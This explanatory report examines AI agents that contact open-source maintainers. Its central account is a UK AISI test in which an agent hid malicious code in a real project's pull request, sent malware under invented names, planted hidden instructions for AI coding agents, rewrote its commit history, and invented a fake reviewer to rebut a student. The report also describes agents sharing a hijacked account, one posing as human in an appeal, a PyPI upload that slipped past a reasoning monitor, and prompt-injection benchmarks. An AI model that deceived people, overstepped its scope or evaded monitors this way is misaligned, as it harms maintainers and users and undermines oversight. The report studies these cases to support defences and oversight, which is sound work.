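Newer models resist injection much better. Anthropic tests its models on a benchmark it built with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site. The measured rates below come from Anthropic's July 2026 results, as reported by TechFeed and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the expected rate after fifteen attempts if each had the same, independent chance of success.

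| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts | Fifteen, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Retries raise an attacker's success rate against Opus 5 tenfold, but they help less than they would if the attempts were independent, presumably because in some scenarios almost every attack fails.

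Anthropic has an interest in these results, but they don't seem unfair to OpenAI. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol had a 3.77% failure rate for instructions hidden in material the agent reads, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment where the attacker adapted to its responses, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that Opus 5 had no failures across 129 browser scenarios, and also mentioned OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

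Cline's issue agent ran on Opus 4.5. In an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, a lower rate than for rival models, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Khan's attack, however, worked every time. A benchmark result is an average over many attacks and settings, but Khan needed only one wording that worked in one setting.

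An attacker could also test different wordings in private. Cline's configuration was public, so anyone could have copied the agent and tried different issue titles, paying only to run the model, then posted only the one that worked. Blocking people after a few failed attempts wouldn't help, because the maintainers would never see the failures.

An attacker can also send the same text to many agents. At a 0.2% success rate, a text posted to 1,000 projects would hijack two agents on average, and at 3.1% it would hijack 31. An operator whose agent reads a few emails a week from known customers can probably accept the lower rate. A public issue tracker is riskier because anyone can post there, and an attacker can choose when and how often to do so.

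An agent that fails once in 500 attempts may well already be harder to fool than a tired volunteer. But an attacker can rehearse on a copy of the agent, which he can't do with a volunteer, and the same agent may be answering issues for a thousand projects at once. The benchmarks may also miss much of what went wrong in *Agents of Chaos*, where a polite stranger asked for something the agent shouldn't have given him.

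### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Nobody can rule out a successful injection, but an operator can limit what the agent is able to do afterwards. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can tell it to find the data and send it to them. Willison advises avoiding the combination altogether. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

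Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this and covers more than theft. It says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta says that if a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions or the operator must have another reliable way to check them.

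Suppose a company's agent can read public issues, access the company's private code and post replies. This agent breaks both rules, because a stranger could open an issue that makes it paste private code into its reply. The company could prevent this by removing any one of those three abilities. Willison cites a real flaw of this kind in GitHub's official tool for connecting agents, which could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests.

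| Removed | How | Work lost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The agent reads only issues written by staff | Help with strangers' bug reports, the main purpose of a public tracker | Staff paste in a customer's text, or someone steals a staff account |
| Private code | The agent sees only published code | Diagnosis of bugs in the private part | A stranger can still make the agent post abuse or bad advice in the company's name |
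| Outside communication | The agent drafts replies and an employee posts them | Immediate replies, and some of the employee's time | The employee approves a bad draft |

Removing outside communication would probably limit this agent the least. It could still read every report and search all the code, and if forty issues arrive a day, checking its drafts at a minute each takes forty minutes. But the company would also have to cut off the agent's internet access, because an agent can leak data through any web request, even one that loads an image. If all the company's code is public anyway, removing private data would barely limit the agent, provided that it can't reach any passwords or keys.

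Meta also allows an agent to switch between configurations during a session. The agent could start without access to the private code and ask the reporter for the version number and the steps that trigger the bug. It would then get access to the code and permanently lose the ability to post, so it couldn't ask follow-up questions after reading the code.

An operator could easily have misapplied the rule to Cline's issue agent. The agent read strangers' text, and it could run commands and write in the tracker. It could see only public code in the repository, so an operator could have counted two properties and approved it. But the agent had all three, because the shared cache gave it a path to the publishing credentials. Operators have to count whatever an agent can reach indirectly, which is hard to know in advance.

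An agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. Willison, posting as simonw in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to anything private. Meta's own post lists spam, the agent's mistakes and excessive privileges among the dangers that the rule doesn't address. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collected 543 suggestions from OpenClaw users for making their agents safer and found that the agents needed several layers of defence.

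When a task does need all three properties, the approval step has to happen outside the conversation. If the agent asks for permission in a chat, anyone it mistakes for its owner can grant it, as the researcher with the borrowed display name could have done. It is safer for the software to hold each message until the owner logs in and releases it, because an attacker who has fooled the agent still can't send anything.

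## The UK test in which an agent deceived a real maintainer

In July 2026, an agent lied to strangers without anyone asking it to, unlike the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, which people had to trick or talk into misbehaving. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given the agent a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The agent tried to solve the exercise by getting malicious code into myNetwork, a real network-scanning program on GitHub. When a student warned the maintainer, the agent invented a second person to contradict the student. The deception failed because the maintainer closed the pull request.

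### 122 attempts at a hacking exercise

A cyber range is a simulated company network. An agent has to break into it and find a protected piece of data, as in a hacking competition. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran seven models 122 times in all on two ranges, to compare a new one with an older one. Each agent worked without human help on a virtual machine with tools for attacking networks.

AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. The public doesn't get the models in this form, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes both choices as common practice in such tests. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI hadn't restricted the agents' network access at all. With the filters off as well, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that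 the agents attacked real targets.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for security work, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 as part of a single line of activity during a 34.5-hour run.

### A wrong guess about myNetwork

That agent couldn't find a way into the simulated network, so it searched the internet for words related to the exercise's fictional theme. One of the words happened to match the name of a repository. This led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the simulated network's records. Neither developer was connected to AISI.

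The agent concluded from these coincidences that a machine in the exercise would automatically download the project's next release, and that it could take over the machine by getting its own code into that release. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that every step in this reasoning was wrong. A merge would not have helped the agent reach its goal, but could have compromised the project's developers and anyone who downloaded its installers. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent replaced its code several times. The last version relied on an address that existed only inside the exercise, so only the earlier ones were dangerous to outsiders.

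The agent looked up both developers, collected their email addresses and opened a GitHub account with the username miraholt31. Its pull request contained a working bug fix with malicious code hidden in it. At first glance, the maintainer would have seen a small, useful change from a newcomer.

The agent also wrote to people directly. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that it sent five file transfers under invented names. Two carried malicious code, and the others urged the maintainer to merge and release the pull request. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened them. In another project, myPhotos, the agent posted an issue with hidden instructions meant to hijack any AI coding agent that read it. The agent was itself a Claude model, and the developer apparently used Claude Code.

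### The student and the invented reviewer

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had received more than 20 internship rejections over the summer. He was looking for GitHub projects to help with, hoping the work would impress employers. He came across the pull request and warned on the project's page that it contained hidden malware, according to *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story published by NDTV.

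The agent changed the code and rewrote the record of its earlier versions, then claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent also opened a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork. "Brandt" wrote that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and miraholt31 thanked her for checking it independently.

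The agent planned this. Willison reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that summarises the agent's reasoning, which included the aim of making the second account's comment look independent. Tekofsky had found no stated intention to deceive behind the AI Village's untrue emails.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He had assumed he was arguing with a person, because he didn't think an AI could lie to real developers. He ran the suspicious code in an isolated container and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it, and both results supported his original view. The maintainer eventually agreed and closed the pull request for security reasons.

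When Demir ran the code, the agent briefly gained control of the container and watched for GitHub credentials, but there were none. If he had run it on his everyday computer, the agent might have gained access to his GitHub account.

AISI credits the maintainer with catching the malicious code, but by Reuters' account Demir found it first. Nobody knows what the maintainer would have done alone. In the Fedora case, the agent's persuasive replies led the installer team to merge the Anaconda patch even though one of its own maintainers had objected. At myNetwork the objection was based on a test, so it was hard to rebut with more explanation. Two accounts favoured merging and one opposed it, so a maintainer who only counted opinions would have seen a majority for merging.

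Demir was also there by luck, since he wasn't one of the project's reviewers. A small project can't count on a stranger having time to read its pull requests. AISI itself says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### How AISI found out

Demir had been arguing with the agent before its operator knew it had contacted anyone. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found the pull request and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had no system that could monitor the agents' actions in real time and block them.

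The 122 runs produced 212,840 messages, too many for people to realistically read during the runs. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 590 hours. AISI screened the messages automatically afterwards, with experts checking by hand. It now plans to add live monitoring and restrict the agents' internet access.

AISI did tell people promptly. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert, and had notified GitHub beforehand. It has also contacted the others affected, including Demir and the maintainer. OpenAI was much slower to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

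### One run in five for Mythos 5

In another run, a Mythos 5 agent created 145 GitHub repositories. Dependabot, a GitHub service that updates projects' dependencies, ran malicious package information from some of them in at least 53 containers. The containers are built to isolate untrusted code, and AISI found no sign that anything escaped. The agent also left a login token for its GitHub account on a public page. Agents in supposedly separate runs found the token, took over the account and left each other instructions in a shared repository. When GitHub suspended the account, a Mythos 5 agent appealed while posing as a human.

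According to Chaos Labs, a Sol agent recovered the token during its own run, used the inherited account, and exposed a malicious server on its test machine to the internet.

The Hacker News warns that Mythos 5's 17 unsanctioned actions and Sol's two are counts, not rates. But AISI reports how many runs each model had, so a rough rate can be calculated. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's. The shares below are calculated from AISI's counts.

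| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Mythos 5 was probably more prone to this than Sol, but the table doesn't reliably show how much more. AISI hasn't shown that it tested the two under matching conditions, and the runs weren't independent. The Sol agent might have done nothing if it hadn't found an account that a Mythos 5 agent had left behind, and the same could be true of some of Mythos 5's nine runs. Even if the runs had been independent, Sol's one in 35 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 15%.

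The clean records of the other five models show even less. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in one run out of 20 would have no incidents in nine runs 63% of the time.

### Why the agent went outside the exercise

AISI's main explanation is that the agent kept looking for a way to finish its task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. Anthropic had seen signs of this before it released the model. It wrote in the system card that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal workings indicate it is aware that it is overstepping. Anthropic also reported there that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test of resistance to prompt injection, so making an agent hard to manipulate may not stop it from manipulating others.

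Persistence explains why the agent kept searching, but not why this run differed from the others. Mythos 5 presumably tried just as hard in its other 34 runs, and AISI found no unsanctioned actions in those. The difference may be what the agents came across. If the repository's name hadn't matched a word from the exercise, this agent might never have picked a real target.

The second explanation is that AISI made a mistake. It gave agents on the harder range the prompt written for the easier one, and in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs this prompt prohibited the intended way in. An agent that followed the prompt literally had no permitted solution. The best response would have been to stop and report this, which would also have alerted AISI to its error.

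The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents went beyond the exercise even though they had the right instructions. In an assessment of four hacking incidents from its own evaluations, Anthropic (2026) later tested this with a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. Having no permitted solution seems to lead agents to go out of scope, but how often they do so depends heavily on the model.

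AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) or limited what they could do on the internet. It says such instructions hadn't clearly been necessary for models trained to behave well. According to Chaos Labs, the prompt did state which networks were in scope and which were out of scope, but that wouldn't have stopped an agent that had convinced itself myNetwork was part of the exercise. A rule against deceiving anyone would still have applied, because an agent can follow it without working out who belongs to the exercise.

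Such a rule takes one sentence, so operators may as well include it. It might not be enough, since the OpenAI model behind pull request 287 broke a clear instruction about where to post its results. AISI could measure the rule's effect by repeating the exercise on an isolated network and including it in half of the prompts.

### Did the agent know the people were real?

AISI isn't certain whether the agent knew it was acting in the real world. At some points its reasoning suggests that it did, and at others that it thought it was still in the exercise. If it thought the maintainer was a character in a hacking game, lying to him was closer to playing the game than to committing fraud.

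Anthropic has tested this excuse in another incident with the same model. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Its prompt said that it had no internet access, which was wrong because of a configuration error. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated.

Anthropic tested whether this belief mattered by rerunning the model from various points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic also showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to copies of Mythos 5 that hadn't seen the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system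 was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it carry on with the task, and regretted initially relying on what Claude said it believed.

The agent at AISI may have reasoned in the same way, but this is an inference from a different incident. AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access, so the agent presumably had less reason to think that GitHub was fake. It did have a theory, though a bad one, that linked the maintainer to the exercise. That theory did not cover Demir, a passer-by, but the agent lied to him too.

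The answer may matter less to an operator than it seems, because an agent that deceives only fictional people is safe to use only if it can reliably tell who is fictional. Mythos 5 seems to have been bad at this in the PyPI case, where recognising the truth would have meant giving up the task.

### What Anthropic and outside experts said

Anthropic referred Reuters to a post saying that the test's "deliberately permissive" conditions didn't represent any of its production models, according to Digi24's *Cum a prins un student un agent AI*. Anthropic's assessment of its own four incidents doesn't cover the AISI case, which it also plans to assess. It found that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions in those four incidents. In AISI's runs, however, agents shared an account and left each other instructions, and the one that attacked myNetwork altered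 the record of what it had done.

AISI said in August that it intended to commission an independent review from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that the two were still settling the review's scope. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks into Anthropic's own four incidents.

Outside experts disagree about how much the AISI case reveals. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of an AI going rogue hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, sees the case as part of a pattern. He argues that AI companies still can't prevent such behaviour, even though they have billions of dollars at stake.

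Mitchell is right about the methods, since tricking people is an ordinary part of hacking. But AISI had asked the agent to hack a simulated network, and myNetwork wasn't in it. The agent targeted myNetwork because it guessed wrong and didn't check, and coding agents can make bad guesses too. Hobbhahn's point about incentives is reasonable, although the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation suggests that companies can reduce the problem.

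Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed a lack of monitoring, which he saw as the common factor in cases at four organisations. He noted that OpenAI's agents had broken out of containment, that Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected theirs to the internet, and that AISI had done so deliberately.

### What a simulation can predict

A full simulation lets testers look for this behaviour without putting outsiders at risk, but the results can be hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model completes a supply-chain attack nobody requested in 25% of simulated runs, and another in 5%.

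The first model is five times as likely to complete such an attack, but part of the gap may come from skill rather than willingness. The figures would be the same if both models tried equally often and the first succeeded more. Both willingness and skill should concern operators, but clearer limits would mainly reduce willingness, so a more skilful agent also needs stronger barriers.

It is also unclear how well a rate measured in simulation predicts behaviour towards real people. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might hold back when they think people are real, but they might also be too quick to decide that people aren't real, as Mythos 5 was.

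### What carries over to ordinary coding agents

The July case can't show how often a coding agent would deceive a maintainer, because most of what happened came from one agent in one very unusual run. An ordinary coding agent runs with its filters on and hasn't been asked to attack anything. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in normal use.

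The test shows that an agent can choose a stranger, write a plausible pull request, fake support for it and cover its tracks when somebody objects, all without any instruction to deceive. Only some of these steps require hacking. Suppose the hotel's programmer tells an agent to get its date fix merged, and the maintainer hesitates. The agent could open a second account and pose as a user who says the fix works perfectly. A cyber filter would have no malware to detect, and the fix might even be good, but the maintainer would be relying on a report from a user who doesn't exist.

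Ordinary software work also has many dead ends. Gooding points out that coding agents often work from incomplete or conflicting instructions, scattered across issues, documentation and the output of their tools. A cautious operator could ask the agent to offer the fix rather than get it merged, because asking for a merge makes the maintainer's agreement part of the task. The operator could also tell the agent that "I couldn't do this" is an acceptable result.

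Neither wording can stop an agent from deceiving people. The agent needed new accounts for most of its deceptions, so an operator can make them much harder by limiting it to one account and blocking websites that the task doesn't need. An operator would learn more from rehearsed refusals, such as those that would test an agent like MJ Rathbun, if the agent could also open a second account in the mock project, with its normal filters on, because the operator could see whether it ever does.

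Monitoring can also help, depending on what the monitor reads. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI upload because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor for a coding agent should therefore check what the agent sends and which account it uses, and give little weight to the agent's explanation of why its actions are harmless.

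## Rules for agent contact set by projects, GitHub, developers and law

Four groups now set rules for what agents may send to strangers. Open-source projects ask who is responsible for a contribution and whether AI helped to write it. GitHub limits which accounts can send pull requests and how many they can send at a time. Agent developers use training and approval steps to try to control whether an agent sends something. Lawmakers and courts deal with disclosure and with who is liable when an agent's message does damage. Many of these rules date from 2026, and hardly anyone has measured whether they work.

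### LLVM's human in the loop

LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any AI tool as long as a person reads and reviews the output before asking anyone else to. That person counts as the author and must be able to answer questions about the work. Contributors must label anything that contains a substantial amount of AI-generated material. The policy covers issues, security reports, design proposals and review comments as well as code.

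The project therefore bans agents that act "in our digital spaces without human approval", and gives GitHub's @claude agent as the example. It has exempted one bot, which maintains a set of build files. Nobody may use AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", for much the same reason Shambaugh gave when he closed MJ Rathbun's pull request.

Under the policy's "golden rule", a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. A maintainer who thinks a contribution fails this test can paste in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the conversation. The same rule applies to careless people and undisclosed agents, which spares the maintainer from having to prove that AI wrote anything. But she still has to read enough of the contribution to judge its worth.

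### Why Linux dropped its AI label

Early in 2026, the Linux kernel's documentation also began to require an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI model that had helped with a change. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming the model gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information.

That month another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed removing the line altogether. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the mailing-list thread *remove the requirement for LLM attribution* because he wanted to know when AI was involved so that he could review the patch accordingly. If he suspected that someone had omitted the label, he could ask, and if they lied, he said, "that's on them".

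At their yearly summit on 8 October, the maintainers agreed to drop the line disclosing AI use. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, which relays a report by LWN, says that contributors had put it on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the latest development cycle. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used AI.

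If AI had also helped with 90% of the changes, 89% of the unlabelled ones would have involved AI, and a reviewer would have learned almost nothing from a missing label. If the true share was only 30%, a missing label would have lowered the chance of AI involvement from 30% to 22%, which still isn't much help. By October Kroah-Hartman supported the removal too, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. Carter, writing 18 days after the summit, still gave the label as an example of clear disclosure.

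Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, wanted to replace it with another disclosure rule. He argued that a rule is useful even if some people cheat, because people learn from it what the project expects. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, replied that the kernel project won't forbid tools for particular tasks, and that he expects people to understand what they are doing.

Torvalds's standard is closer to what a maintainer needs to know, but it is hard to check in writing. The agent that got its patch into Fedora's installer answered every question plausibly. Pinchart's rule would at least let a maintainer close a pull request because its sender had lied, without first deciding whether the code was good.

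As of November, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document still had the rules that matter most for contact. Only people may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the sender has the right to submit the code. When working on a bug, an AI assistant should read the project's instructions, try to reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, find out who maintains the code and state what it couldn't do. It then leaves the result for a person to review, because it "must never send anything itself".

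The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to describe their tools, their prompts and how they tested the change. Maintainers can give the work extra scrutiny or reject it outright. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that maintainers now also use several AI models to review each patch, to help catch one model's fabrications that another would miss.

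### Bans and sponsors

Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) forbids contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. The council can reconsider if somebody shows that a tool avoids all three problems. The ban doesn't cover software that Gentoo packages from elsewhere, so Gentoo's packagers didn't have to drop the Perl libraries that the koan bot had worked on.

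Few projects ban AI-generated contributions. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) cites a site that tracks the AI policies of 221 prominent projects, of which 24 (about 11%) have a ban. This is close to the 10% in Carter's survey. Most of the other projects accept AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

A ban on AI contributions saves maintainers from judging how carefully someone checked a model's work. But they still have to find out that AI was involved, and contributors disclosed it in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop. A ban will also keep away honest contributors who used AI well, though anyone willing to lie can get around it just by deleting the label that discloses AI use.

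In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project keep a list of people its maintainers have vouched for. Software can then automatically close pull requests from anyone else. Maintainers can also list someone as denounced. At Ghostty, a newcomer first posts a short request explaining the planned change in their own words.

Reading a paragraph takes a maintainer much less time than reading a patch, and she can turn down an unwanted idea before anybody writes the code. But an agent can also write the paragraph. Projects can use each other's lists, so a trusted contributor doesn't have to start again at each one, but this also spreads mistakes. If Kai Gritun's merged code had led one project to vouch for it, every project that relied on that list would have let it contribute.

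### Limits on GitHub accounts

GitHub's controls apply whether or not AI wrote the contribution. By February 2026, projects could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people they have given access to the repository. On 17 June, GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests a user without write access can have open in a repository at once. Someone who reaches the cap has to close one, or wait for one to be merged, before opening another. In August, GitHub let organisations set the cap for all their repositories together (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

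GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* says an agent's pull requests count towards its user's cap, but drafts don't. The post's evidence is quotes from three maintainers, with no figures from before and after the cap. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, says the cap has helped his team want to review pull requests again.

Earlier cases give some idea of what a cap could do. Kai Gritun sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, so even a cap of one would have stopped at most eight. The 1,786 pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop came from 1,074 authors, so a cap of one would have stopped at most 712, or 40%. The real number would have been lower, because the cap counts only open pull requests and half of the unmerged ones were closed within about six hours.

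GitHub acknowledges that a per-repository cap does not stop someone from sending one pull request to each of hundreds of projects, and says it is exploring controls that would. Chiang argues that the limits reduce volume but do not solve the problem of trust. The worst cases support this, since MJ Rathbun needed only one pull request to matplotlib and AISI's agent only one to myNetwork.

Exemptions from the cap on open pull requests make it depend on trust again. A project can put people on a bypass list, and since 28 October it can also exempt accounts that have reached a certain age or had a certain number of pull requests merged there, Chiang reports. The old Fedora account would have passed an age test, and an agent could try to get enough pull requests merged to qualify. For GRASS, a free mapping program, Choinière (2026) left the bypass list empty so that the cap would still apply if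 someone hijacked a close collaborator's account, as he explained in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*.

### AutoGPT's agreement as an agent detector

AutoGPT requires each contributor to sign a contributor licence agreement, a legal document that covers the use of their code. The project uses this to check for a person without asking about AI, because signing requires opening a browser, visiting another website and logging in with GitHub. Tindle says agents are bad at this, partly because most people don't want an agent logged in to their GitHub account in a browser. If nobody has signed after a week, the project closes the pull request and invites the contributor to sign and reopen it. Tindle described the process in GitHub's interview *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, when AutoGPT had around 150 open pull requests, many of them written by agents.

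The agreement stops agents that work only from a command line. It wouldn't reliably stop an AI Village agent, which does everything through a browser, or the AISI agent that opened GitHub accounts by itself. An operator can also sign without reading the patch. Even so, the account's owner sees the request to sign and may not have known about the pull request until then.

AutoGPT also found that agents rarely read its contribution guide, no matter how much the project improved the text. They did read instruction files placed beside the code they were changing, so the project moved its rules there. It told agents that it would automatically close pull requests that didn't follow its template, and they began following the template before the project had turned the automation on. The template asks for a test plan, worded to prompt the agent to run the program and try the change. Tindle says AutoGPT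 now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, though many don't fit the project's plans.

This is one maintainer's impression, but it matters for the argument between Pinchart and Torvalds, because a written rule may change what people's agents do even if the people themselves ignore it. AutoGPT's files work much like a prompt injection, since an outsider writes text for somebody else's agent to obey. But AutoGPT's maintainers do it openly, about their own project, and ask for things the agent's operator would probably want anyway.

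### What happens to honest newcomers

All of these controls also restrict some people who have done nothing wrong. A cap is usually a mild restriction, because most newcomers have only one change to offer, but it is more severe when reviews are slow. If a project takes six weeks to review each pull request and sets a cap of one, a keen contributor can submit only about nine a year. They can prepare other changes as drafts, which don't count toward the cap, but an agent can also open any number of drafts.

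Restricting pull requests to collaborators shuts out every newcomer, however good. Chiang worries more about a setting from 29 June that restricts issues to collaborators, because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report problems. Maintainers who turn it on may never hear about bugs that only users can see.

Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software, replies that the cap lets his project keep accepting a manageable amount of outside work. Tindle points out that nobody has to accept every contribution, and that SQLite, a widely used database, accepts bug reports but no outside code. He suggests crediting people as co-authors when he rebuilds their changes himself. He is also gentler with contributors who ignore AutoGPT's template, because they are probably human.

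The kernel's maintainers are less welcoming. Nearly 800 people contributed for the first time in the latest cycle, and Torvalds said at the summit that it was time to make contributing harder for newcomers. He blamed the growing number of patches on people who know neither the kernel nor their tools. Another maintainer, Arnd Bergmann, liked a half-joking proposal for a "Not-assisted-by" label, which he could use to decide whom to spend time helping.

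LLVM's policy gives the best reason for caution, which is that newcomers are a project's future maintainers. A project loses more than it gains if it saves ten hours of review this month but drives off someone who would have reviewed for the next five years. A cap seems unlikely to drive such people away, but barring non-collaborators could, and the project would never know whom it had lost.

### What developers tell their models

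OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to stay within the scope of autonomy the user has agreed to, avoid side effects the user wouldn't endorse, and prefer reversible steps. It also tells them to treat instructions in web pages and files as information rather than orders.

The rule on side effects depends mostly on what the user would accept. It protects a user whose agent is about to delete the wrong folder, but it gives less protection to someone like Rob Pike. Sage would have accepted the email to him because it hadn't expected anyone to mind.

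Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to behave like a good professional, who doesn't harm or deceive outsiders on a client's behalf. Claude should be considerate to people it deals with even when it isn't working for them, and must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A maintainer who asks should therefore get a true answer, but the rule doesn't require Claude to label every pull request. The constitution also says that pausing for confirmation is most worthwhile just before a destructive action, and that it is fine to report that a task can't be done as specified.

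The Mythos 5 agent at AISI did nearly the opposite when it invented a reviewer to answer a student. This isn't a clean test, because the constitution is written for Anthropic's general-access models and Mythos 5 was a restricted one. But it is a good reason to read such documents as statements of a developer's aims, and to control separately what an agent can send.

### Which messages need approval

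That control is usually an approval step, and products differ in where they put it. In its standard mode, Claude Code asks before running a command that could change something, including the one that opens a pull request. The user can allow a command permanently or turn the questions off. OpenAI's Codex normally runs commands without internet access and asks before going beyond that limit. GitHub's Copilot agent opens the pull request itself once someone assigns it an issue. An OpenClaw agent running on a schedule can send messages while its operator is asleep.

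In its 2026 measurement, Anthropic put irreversible actions at 0.8% of tool calls. It also found signs of some human involvement in 73% of calls, leaving about a quarter with none apparent. A person could be involved by typing the original request without approving each message.

Repeatedly approving an agent's actions also tires people. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests. Perhaps nearly all of those requests were sensible, but a person who approves requests that often is likely to stop reading them. Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second model judges the actions instead. In Anthropic's own tests, the second model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

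It would be better if agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a day and 0.8% are irreversible, its operator would see eight requests and could read each one properly. This is close to Willison's proposal that people stay in the loop for actions that affect others. Those eight calls are hard to recognise, because a coding agent can send an email, a web request or a pull request from the same command line it uses to run tests. An operator can avoid this problem by posting the agent's drafts by hand and giving it no account that can post.

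An approval step still leaves the decision to the operator, who wants the fix accepted and won't be the one reviewing it. The operator may catch a message they never meant to send, but is less likely to ask whether a message is worth a stranger's time.

### Does Article 50 cover a pull request?

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes some disclosure a legal duty. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The July law that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems left this duty in place.

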